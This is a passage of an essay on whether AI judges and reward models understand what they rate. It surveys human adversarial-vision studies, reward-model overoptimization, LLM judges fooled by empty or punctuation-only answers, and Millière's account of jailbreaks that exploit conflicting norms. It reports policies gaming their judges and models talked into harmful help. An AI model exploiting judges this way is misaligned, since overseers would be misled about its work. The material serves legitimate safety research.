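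### Guessing a machine's mistakes

People might also share something with networks if they can work out why a strange picture fooled one. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled image classifiers and asked them to guess the classifier's answer. In the first of eight experiments, the pictures were odd patterns that a network had confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. People chose the network's label over one taken at random from another picture 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

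Later experiments used harder choices and other kinds of pictures, including colored static, altered handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures. In one, people chose from 48 labels at once, and 88 percent of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. That figure counts anyone who did even slightly better than guessing, so it doesn't measure how strongly people agreed with the network.

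Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that people chose the network's label for only about 10 percent of the pictures in that experiment, compared with the 2 percent expected from guessing. Across two versions of the experiment, none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on as many as half the pictures. By the original way of counting, even blindfolded participants would have appeared to agree with the network 45 percent of the time.

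Dujmović and colleagues also varied the wrong answers that people could choose from. One picture contained a bright orange curve, and the network had labeled it a volcano. Volcano is a good guess if the alternatives are random objects, but the choice is harder if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also have an orange glow. People chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time with random alternatives and 28.5 percent with plausible ones, where chance was 25 percent. The network had been more than 99 percent confident with all 1,000 of its labels available. People could evidently see what sort of thing the picture resembled, but seldom well enough to pick the network's label over similar ones.

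Even strong agreement with the classifier would not have shown that the pictures fooled people. A mother can predict that her toddler will call a wolf a dog without making the mistake herself. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. The participants may have seen only that a blob looked like a bagel. The classifier could not give that answer because it had to choose from a fixed list of labels.

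### Changes found with hardened networks

The largest effects on people come from images made with networks that adversarial training had already made harder to fool. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of animals, then asked people to sort each picture into one of nine categories, including dog, bird, fish, crab and insect. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, about three times as long as in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, with no burst of patterns afterward.

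The researchers limited the total size of the change rather than the change to any single pixel. A picture consisted of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If δᵢ is the change to the *i*th number, the size of the whole change is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀,₅₂₈²).

The largest possible change, from an all-black picture to an all-white one, is √150,528, or about 388. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. The main tests used changes of up to 30 because random changes of that size hardly affect what people see.

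With changes of size 30 designed using a hardened network, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The method also succeeded 55 percent of the time on pictures from the internet and social media. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect, and neither did changes designed using an ordinary network. Varying the time people had from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

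People, like the classifier that added up 10,000 pixels, can therefore ignore a large random change but respond strongly to an aimed change of the same size. The hardened networks were still easier to disrupt than people. Disrupting people as often as a second hardened network, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, generally took a change about twice as large.

It is less clear that these people were wrong. If a few strokes of shading turn a dog's ear into a bird's beak, someone who reports a bird may be describing the new picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues could call their viewers' answers mistakes because people with more time identified the same pictures correctly. They warned that studying how to fool people without a time limit would require a better standard than people's own labels. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the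 original photograph's label, which assumes that the change was too small to alter what the picture showed. Their results may instead mean that a numerically small change can greatly alter what a picture shows, just as deleting "not" from a denial reverses its meaning.

### Bananas and crocodiles

Wichmann and Geirhos maintain that nobody has found a proper adversarial example for human vision. Such an example would be a tiny change, within a fixed limit, that makes a viewer misclassify a picture they would otherwise get right. The method must also work on any picture and, for the stronger form of attack, produce any chosen wrong answer. They exclude pictures that are hard to make out, ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit drawing, and the known visual illusions. All of these depend on a particular picture or arrangement of shapes, but an adversarial search can start from any picture.

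Wichmann and Geirhos illustrate this with what they call the crocodile conjecture. A standard network classifies a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after an attack that changes no color value by more than 1 percent of its range. They think that no change within this limit could make a person see a crocodile. They describe an experiment that could prove them wrong, in which a viewer looks directly at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and chooses between "banana" and "crocodile".

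The results of Gaziv and colleagues do not refute the conjecture. If each of the 150,528 numbers changes by 0.01, the whole change has size 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9. Their strongest results came from changes of size 30, nearly eight times as large. Even with their most efficient network, the change had to reach a size of about 9 before people chose the target category more than 10 percent of the time.

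In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) gives a related reason for rejecting the comparison with illusions. Making a good illusion takes skill and effort, whereas a computer can find adversarial examples for many images in a single step. Borji thinks human vision trades a negligible amount of accuracy, on a tiny part of what it could see, for great reliability on the rest. Networks can fail on slightly altered versions of almost any image, sometimes in ways that would be harmful.

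The difficulty of making illusions is a flawed measure of how well people resist deception, because an artist cannot run this kind of search on a viewer's brain. Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because they searched for weaknesses in human vision using networks that resemble it only imperfectly. A search with a better model of vision might find smaller changes that work.

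The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it included two networks that were not used in the search. The altered pictures fooled those networks between 57 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the type of picture and the test. With the same kind of picture, people's error rate rose by only a few percentage points, although they had less than a tenth of a second to look. The comparison still favors people somewhat, since the two test networks were more like the ten used in the search than a brain is. But a difference this large is hard to explain by the search method alone.

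People and ordinary image networks are therefore not fooled to the same degree, and usually not by the same changes, so human illusions don't show that machine errors are harmless. This difference doesn't refute the original argument, which requires only that a person can understand and still make errors, as the hurried viewer does.

A defender of the robustness requirement could lower the standard and require only as much robustness as people have. Ordinary image networks would fail this test. But the human level is not obviously the right threshold, because some human robustness has nothing to do with concepts. Zhou and Firestone point out that people may miss the faint pattern on the altered panda because their eyes cannot detect it, and that some such patterns are too weak to change any pixel on a monitor. A viewer with poor eyesight might resist even more of these patterns without understanding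 pandas any better.

### Steering what people choose

Pictures are very different from the plans and answers that AI judges rate. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a network to imitate how people behave in simple decision tasks. They trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, then used the adversary on real people. This is closer to what happens when a policy trains against an AI judge, because the adversary used responses to learn which inputs would produce the target behavior.

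In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options and sometimes won a reward. The adversary set when each option would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. It steered players toward one option by placing the other's rewards at moments when they were unlikely to choose it and so would miss them. Players chose that option about 70 percent of the time. In another task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The adversary rearranged the order of the symbols, which increased mistakes by almost a quarter.

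Everyone in the second task knew the rule, so their slips were failures to apply it. The players in the first task made no obvious mistake. They preferred the option that had rewarded them more often, which is reasonable if you don't know that an opponent is arranging the rewards. The adversary controlled their choices through the evidence it gave them. The raters who saw only "a quiet period of adjustment" in the care-home plan were in a similar position, and their approval was little evidence of whether they understood kindness.

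### Moral judgments that depend on order

Moral philosophers should be among the people least likely to change a verdict for an irrelevant reason. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Some of their questions described a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people think diverting the trolley is more acceptable than pushing the man.

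The researchers gave such cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. People who judged the push first tended to judge the switch more like the push, and so more harshly, than people who judged the switch first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this effect as everyone else, and the order even influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterward.

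In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of order. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very questions, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less susceptible.

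The 2015 study also tested a well-known effect of wording. In the original experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants imagined that a disease threatened 600 people and chose between a program with a certain result and a gamble. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When it was described as "400 people will die", only 22 percent did, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Philosophers in the 2015 study also showed a substantial effect.

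As with the judge's response to warm wording, the verdict changes while the facts stay the same. We can also detect a mistake here without knowing the right answer. If a philosopher would call the switch acceptable in one order and unacceptable in the other, and order is no reason for either verdict, she would be wrong at least once. Thinking about different versions of the problem didn't bring the two groups closer together, which it should have done if their verdicts differed because the first case taught them something about the second, such as that it matters whether a person's death is the means of saving the others.

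The errors are also modest. The researchers chose the orders and wordings by hand instead of searching for the worst ones, and trolley cases are difficult because there are good reasons on both sides. None of the studies showed that a change of order can make a philosopher approve of hiding residents' letters for no reason. So the studies give limited support to parity, by showing that people we credit with moral understanding make predictable errors that training and reflection do not always remove.

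Arguments can sway people more than a change of order can. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is evidence that AI systems can influence people's judgments and choices, but it doesn't show that anyone was fooled. A donor could give the same amount whether she had learned that a charity does excellent work or had given in to skillful pressure.

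### What makes a value judgment mistaken?

A person can compare the lengths of two lines with a ruler, and can usually tell whether a photograph shows a spider by looking longer. There is no similar way to check whether something is kind. Developers evaluate an AI judge against people's judgments, which are sometimes wrong. If whatever a person said about kindness were correct by definition, nobody could ever fool her about it, and the argument from parity would have no examples. An AI judge's "error" would then be only a disagreement with whoever was asked.

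Appealing to a careful person's verdict, *V*(*y*), leaves open how careful she must be. One answer is to use *V*\*(*y*), the verdict she would endorse if she knew the relevant facts, had plenty of time and considered the case from several sides. If *V*ₜ(*y*) is the verdict she gives at a particular time, perhaps after one quick reading, then she is mistaken about *y* when *V*ₜ(*y*) ≠ *V*\*(*y*). On this account, the raters who approved the misleading summary were wrong by their own standards, because they would withdraw their approval if they read the page about the letters.

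Reflection works well as a standard when the mistake depends on a missing fact. It works less well for the trolley cases, because extra thought did not remove the effect of order. If a philosopher would settle on one verdict after considering the switch first and another after considering the push first, then *V*\* depends on where she starts. There may be no fact about which verdict is mistaken unless some moral truth exists apart from what people would endorse. Reflection also involves weighing arguments, so a persuasive enough arguer could influence the result. The standard therefore has to exclude manipulation, but deciding what counts as manipulation already requires some judgment about good and bad reasons.

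Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that the problem could be much more serious than a few awkward cases. Machine learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and in conditions unlike their training, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. The human mind is partly a collection of learned mechanisms that nobody designed with much foresight. He suspects that people's values make sense only within a limited and poorly defined range of situations, and that people judge badly outside that range.

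One objection is that a person's values can't be wrong in the way a classifier's label for a panda can, because the values are themselves the standard of correctness. Wei Dai replies that people's reactions to unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and that it would be odd to treat random reactions as someone's real values and then try to satisfy them as fully as possible.

Others doubt the analogy because people can reason explicitly as well as react. Someone may notice that her quick reaction conflicts with her reasoning and stop, much as the woman with the ruler stops trusting her eyes. Wei Dai agrees that this gives some protection, but points out that reasoning and intuition can err in the same direction, as they do when people believe what suits them. He suggests that the equivalent of an adversarial example would be an extremely persuasive argument for a false conclusion, and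 that cults and conspiracy theories may be cases where people have already exploited such weaknesses in others. Another participant in the discussion replied that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those people evolved in, while image networks fail on pictures almost identical to their training data.

The vision experiments make Wei Dai's suspicion more plausible, since they show that people can be steady under random changes and still respond strongly to targeted ones. But those experiments tested perception rather than values, and the studies of order and wording tried too few changes to show how far the reliable range extends. A proper test would search for plans that people approve of and later regret approving, with enough time and information afterward to tell regret from a change of mood.

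The care-home plan shows how the answer can depend on the person. Suppose a manager reads the warmly worded version and approves it. If she is appalled when a colleague points out that the staff will be lying to the residents, her approval was a mistake by her own standards, and her reaction is good evidence that she already understood kindness. Another manager may know about the lie from the start, think about it for a month, hear from the families and still believe that three months without letters is the kindest way to help people settle in. Most people would say he is wrong, but they can't show it just by appealing to what he would think on reflection, because he has reflected and still approves of the plan.

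## How do AI judges fail, and can they see their errors?

An AI judge, like the manager who approved the care-home plan, might recognize its mistake under better conditions. Researchers have measured how often judges approve bad outputs and, in a few cases, whether they do better when they reason for longer or get the question in a different form. Most of these experiments test judgments of whether an answer is correct or helpful, rather than moral judgments, where errors are harder to establish.

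### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries, then trained policies to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They varied the penalty for drifting from the original model, which let them optimize some policies for high scores much further than others. They then judged the policies by asking people which summaries they preferred.

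People liked summaries lightly optimized against the reward model better than the original model's. As optimization continued, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less and less. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Some of the most heavily optimized summaries contained runs of question marks and misspelled pleas for help.

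The researchers also tested reward models on summaries with small edits that changed the meaning, and the models agreed with people about which version was better nearly as often as people agreed with each other. Reward models of this kind could therefore detect fine differences in meaning and still fail under optimization, although the optimization test used an earlier reward model. Because people's preferences were the standard, the experiment could not reveal a flaw that both the reward model and the raters missed.

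### Formulas for overoptimization

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

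They measured how far optimization had moved a policy π from the starting policy π₀ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = E[ log( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) ],

where the average is over answers *y* that the optimized policy writes. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy writes answers that the original would rarely have written. The formulas use its square root, *d*.

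The researchers compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The divergence is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and picking from 60,000 gives about 3.2. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the policy itself. If *R* is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, the results fit

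*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The first, α, sets how fast the true reward rises initially, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. For best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the maximum gain and the distance to the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears about 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

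Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the true reward well even beyond the range they had used to choose it.

The two coefficients correspond to different kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's errors are random noise, and both the noise and the true reward are normally distributed. The fraction of an increase in score that reflects real improvement is

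Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) ).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This noise makes the gains smaller than the score suggests, but the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting this loss. Because noise doesn't explain the later fall in true reward, they attribute most of that fall, and most of β, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

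Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same average error on ordinary comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. If so, accuracy and robustness improve together, at least among similar models.

The curves don't show whether the reward models understood what they were rating. A judge that relied entirely on length would produce a rise and a fall if quality increased with length only up to a point. A judge that understood quality would also produce them if it made a few large errors that the search could find. The rise does show that the scores tracked something useful beyond the starting policy's typical answers.

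One common defense, a penalty for drifting from the original model, worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Another common defense, retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes, looked more promising in theory. If the coefficients stay the same and training has *k* equal stages, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, which would offset some of the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise.

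The judge and the standard were language models of the same family, so they may have made the same mistakes, ones that people would notice. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

### What later measurements added

The same pattern appears in some newer methods that train a policy directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested such methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length, a known shortcut, was not the whole cause. Smaller policies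 relied more on length than larger ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional preference data helps. In their mathematical model, a policy can improve on its starting point by at most

σ √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ),

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, *K* is the largest divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. A policy that may not move far cannot improve much, however good its judge is. A policy that may move as far as it likes is still limited by how much the comparisons reveal. Developers should therefore let *K* grow roughly in line with log(*pM*), because a larger allowance risks overoptimization.

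The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The highest true reward that best-of-*n* sampling reached with each judge grew approximately as √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent.

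The exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. For the smallest judge, √log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation and log *M* 99.0 percent, a difference too small to matter. Growth in proportion to √*M* or *M* fitted far worse. For the larger judges, √log *M* did better in the statistical tests. As in the earlier work, a model supplied the true reward. Aouad and colleagues mention human preferences as a natural next test.

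The reward models improved the choice of answers to 128 prompts that were absent from their training data, so they must have learned something that applied to new answers rather than only memorizing comparisons. Their peak performance still grew at the rate the mathematical model predicts, even though that model describes a judge that can only memorize. It treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so learning about one answer reveals nothing about another.

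### Accepting answers that contain nothing

The failures described so far emerged gradually as optimization increased. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a cruder one while training a policy to answer questions. Given each question, a language model with 72 billion parameters judged whether the policy's answer matched a correct reference answer. During one run, the policy's answers shrank to a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

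The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten nearly empty responses, including a blank one, punctuation marks and phrases that only introduce an answer. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. The standard instructions told the general-purpose judges to reject any response that was unclear or incomplete.

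In the table below, agreement with people is Cohen's kappa on 500 ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average covers all ten responses and all five collections, and the last column gives the worst single combination of response and collection.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
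| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | not reported | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not reported | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The same 7B model after ordinary judge training | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same 7B model with added counterexamples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

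Zhao and colleagues write that punctuation alone could make GPT-4o accept up to 35 percent of these answers. In their detailed results, however, the 35.9 percent rate is for a blank response to grade-school arithmetic problems. The highest rate for an actual punctuation mark was 24.4 percent. Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose judges in the table, so these figures describe the judges of 2025.

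Accuracy on ordinary answers predicted this weakness poorly. The small Qwen model and the large Llama model agreed with people about equally well, but one accepted an eighth of the empty answers and the other accepted four-fifths. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' experiments, which suggest that equally accurate judges are equally robust. However, their reward models came from one family and learned from one source of labels, while these judges differed in design and training.

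Within the Qwen family, the rate of false acceptances rose, fell and then rose again with size, so bigger models were not reliably safer. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but a judge that rejected everything would accept none, and this model's agreement with people was only 0.10.

The weakness also appears outside mathematics. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier studies of judges that choose the better of two answers, which is closer to rating helpfulness than checking an answer against a reference. The order of the answers influenced the choice, certain stock phrases made poor answers more likely to win, and nonsensical text could score well on several standard tests.

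### What a cheap repair reveals

To fix this fault, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 counterexamples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each counterexample was the first sentence of a longer solution, such as a restatement of the problem, labeled "no". They checked that none of the ten test responses was among the counterexamples. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost no empty answers and still agreed with people on ordinary ones.

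The judge may already have had the right concept and only misapplied it, since 20,000 sentences seem too few to teach a model what it means for two answers to match. The repair also worked on blanks and punctuation marks, which look nothing like the added sentences, so the judge must have learned more than a list of forbidden openings.

But the counterexamples were short as well as empty, so the judge might have learned another shortcut, rejecting short responses. Its good record on ordinary answers is evidence against this only if enough of the correct ones were short. A better test would check whether the judge accepts a bare correct answer, such as the single number that solves the problem.

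Most of the improvement also came before the counterexamples were added. Ordinary training as a judge reduced the average rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent, and the counterexamples reduced it to 0.1 percent. The untrained model received different instructions from the other two, which may account for part of the first drop. Success after retraining is limited evidence about what the original model had understood.

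Another experiment is more informative because it left the judge's parameters unchanged. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rate of accepting empty answers fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school arithmetic, and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on harder mathematics. The model could therefore already tell that an empty response doesn't match a number, and something about seeing the question had interfered.

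When the model sees the question, it may solve it, find that the reference answer is right, and mistakenly say yes to that instead of judging whether the submitted answer matches the reference. This can't be the full explanation, because removing the question only reduced the rate from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a collection of general reasoning questions.

For mathematics, then, the evidence favors the view that the judge has the concept of a matching answer but often fails to apply it. It would be a mistake to extend this conclusion to kindness or honesty, because nobody can give the judge a reference answer for those.

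### When moral verdicts follow the wording

A judge of moral value can err by changing its verdict when a plan is reworded but the reasons for or against it stay the same. It can also err by keeping its verdict when a small change in the description alters those reasons. A judge that gave every plan a 5 would avoid the first mistake but constantly make the second.

Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found the first kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave language models and people realistic moral dilemmas and varied how they worded the question. Most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. The models also favored inaction over action more strongly than people did.

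A bias toward answering "no" is a different fault from not knowing what matters in a dilemma. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and the biases appeared to come mostly from that training. This suggests that the training added a habit of answering to whatever the models had already learned about morality, though it doesn't show that what they had learned was sound.

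In the earlier experiment with 30 moral scenarios, models' ratings barely moved when rewording changed what happened, which is an example of the second type of failure. This type is more serious for a judge of value. A company can detect the first type by asking separately whether a plan is kind and whether it is unkind, then looking for contradictions. To detect the second, someone has to recognize that the two descriptions should be judged differently.

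The order and wording of a question can sway philosophers too, so a judge that sometimes contradicts itself may still be no worse than people. But the people who answered the same questions didn't share the models' lean toward "no". Both experiments tested models on cases that researchers wrote by hand, and neither trained a policy to get a high moral rating. They show that wording can change a judge's answers to moral questions, but not how bad the plans would become if a policy exploited this weakness.

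### Reasoning for longer

If a judge's error is a slip, more time might correct it, as it does for someone who misidentifies a spider after seeing it for less than a tenth of a second. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this by having two Qwen models reason step by step before each verdict, repeat the process five times and go with the majority.

The larger model's average rate of accepting empty answers fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent. On general knowledge questions it fell from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but on grade-school arithmetic, the easiest mathematical material, it rose from 87.6 to 95.5 percent. The smaller model accepted more empty answers nearly everywhere its rate had room to rise, and its average rate on the arithmetic problems rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

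If an AI judge tends to solve the problem instead of comparing the answers, asking it to reason would probably entrench its wrong verdicts, because it would have more opportunity to solve the problem. A person can make the same mistake by checking a calculation several times without noticing that it answers a different problem.

Voting makes occasional errors less likely but consistent ones more likely, and a search tends to find consistent errors. If a judge is wrong 30 percent of the time on a particular answer, the majority of five independent attempts is wrong about 16 percent of the time. If the judge is wrong 70 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 84 percent of the time. The experiment combined voting with reasoning, so it can't show how much each contributed.

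Zhao and colleagues cite work in which reasoning and voting improved judges that had no reference answer to compare with. In their own tests, o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, accepted fewer empty answers than GPT-4o. However, the two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the improvement, and o1 still accepted more than a third of the responses in its worst case.

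### Asking separately and explaining the case

A judge might also give a better verdict when asked a narrower question. GPT-4o recognized that a word it had used in a poem didn't rhyme when researchers asked about that word alone. Removing the question from the mathematics judge's instructions had a similar effect, because the judge then had only the comparison to make. In both cases the network could give the right answer, but the form of the original task prevented it.

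For the care-home plan, a company could ask the judge whether the staff tell the residents the truth about their letters. If the judge answers no and still rates the plan 9 for kindness, it has identified the decisive fact but not used it in the rating. This would rule out a misreading of the plan, but it wouldn't show whether the judge treats deception as a reason against calling a plan kind. The company would also need to know already that the letters were the problem, and it wouldn't know to ask about them if everyone had missed the problem in an optimized plan.

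Explaining the error to the judge seems the closest parallel to the colleague who speaks to the manager, but language models often agree with whoever is talking to them. A judge that lowers its rating after hearing why the plan is cruel might lower it after any confident criticism. An experiment therefore also needs to give the judge equally confident explanations of why its correct ratings are wrong. Suppose a judge withdraws 90 percent of its mistaken ratings after a good explanation. If it also withdraws 85 percent of its correct ratings after a bad one, the 90 percent is little evidence that it recognized its mistakes. If it withdraws only 10 percent of its correct ratings, it is distinguishing good reasons from bad ones, which is part of what Hills means by understanding.

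Zhao and colleagues didn't run a test like this. Their counterexamples had the label "no" but no reasons, so the results show that training can change a judge's verdicts, but not that the judge can recognize an error when someone points it out.

### Millière's argument about conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), gives a more general account of why models do the wrong thing even when they seem able to identify it as wrong. He focuses on models that answer users, and on people who talk them into giving harmful help. Developers train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but some requests make it impossible to be all three. Millière argues that many of the most effective manipulations work by creating or disguising such a conflict.

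Philosophers distinguish a reason for doing something from a conclusion about what to do once every reason has been weighed. In W. D. Ross's example, someone can keep a promise only by failing to prevent a serious accident. The promise is still a reason to act, but preventing the accident matters more. People often react to such conflicts by habit or emotion, and con artists exploit this by creating urgency or appealing to authority. But people can also stop and ask which consideration matters more, and Millière thinks this ability is the main reason they are harder to manipulate than language models.

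He argues that language models lack this ability. Training on people's preferences rewards particular kinds of response to particular kinds of request, which gives the model a set of dispositions. When two of them conflict, the wording of the request determines which one the model acts on. He calls this alignment shallow for that reason, and also because the training makes harmful abilities harder to reach without removing them, and a small amount of additional training can bring them back.

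Millière considers the objection that the models simply fail to notice when a story is absurd. He replies that they can usually identify an implausible story when asked directly, and that some manipulations involve plausible stories. He thinks the models instead fail to weigh one norm against another.

Millière's examples come from DeepSeek R1, an open model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning. In some of them, the reasoning included a safety concern, but the final answer still gave the harmful help. He concludes that producing text that resembles deliberation is not enough. To really deliberate, a model would have to detect the conflict between norms, assess how much each norm matters in the case, settle the conflict on principle and then let the outcome control what it does.

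The argument fits the AI judge's response to the answer about the business plan. A frank reply might have been unkind, and a comforting one might have been dishonest. The evasive reply avoided that choice by sounding both candid and warm. A judge that deliberated would have asked whether the woman had learned anything about her plan. On Millière's account, this judge had learned in training to respond favorably to candid phrases and to warm ones, and the reply used both.

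The extension has limits because a judge has no user to please, and a request to rate an answer doesn't incline it to approve the way a plea for help inclines an assistant to help. Its errors may therefore have other causes. The mathematics judges accepted empty answers even though no norms were in conflict, so a failure to deliberate about values can't explain judges' errors in general.

Millière's evidence also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. In the cases where R1 noted the danger and went ahead, it had met at least part of the first requirement, since it had detected a reason against helping. It failed later, when its answer did not follow from that written reasoning. In their work on competence, Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating such a failure as proof that the ability is absent. Millière also reports that o1 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4 on one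 standard test, which suggests that training a model to reason can help even if it doesn't solve the problem. His examples show that R1's good general reasoning did not ensure good moral judgment, but they can't show that later models have the same weakness.

A judge can also fail to weigh two values properly while understanding both. A new doctor may understand honesty and compassion and still handle a frightened patient badly. If Millière is right that models recognize the relevant facts and norms when asked about them, that is evidence against the claim that every fooled model lacks understanding. But a company that needs one overall rating for each answer still has a problem, because the rating depends on how the judge combines the two values. The company could test this by presenting the same conflict several times and asking for an overall verdict each time, with instructions that stress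 honesty in some versions and kindness in others. If the emphasis alone decides which answer wins, the judge isn't weighing the reasons in the case.

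## How can a missing concept be told from a blind spot?

An AI judge that misrates a plan may lack the concept it needs, or it may have the concept but still go wrong on a limited set of inputs, called a blind spot. It is hard to tell which is the case when the concept involves human values, partly because people can dispute the right rating. The board game Go avoids that dispute because its rules determine who wins. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, yet researchers have found that they make a mistake an amateur can see.

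### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) defines a group as stones of one color that connect along the lines, and a group's liberties as the empty intersections next to it. A player who occupies an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

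A player can protect a group by enclosing empty space, which players call an eye. An opponent can still capture a group with one eye by surrounding it and then playing inside the eye. Two separate eyes make a group safe, as *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains, because a stone placed in either one would have no liberties of its own. Players call a safe group alive. They call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. The same rules apply to a group that closes into a ring.

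### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

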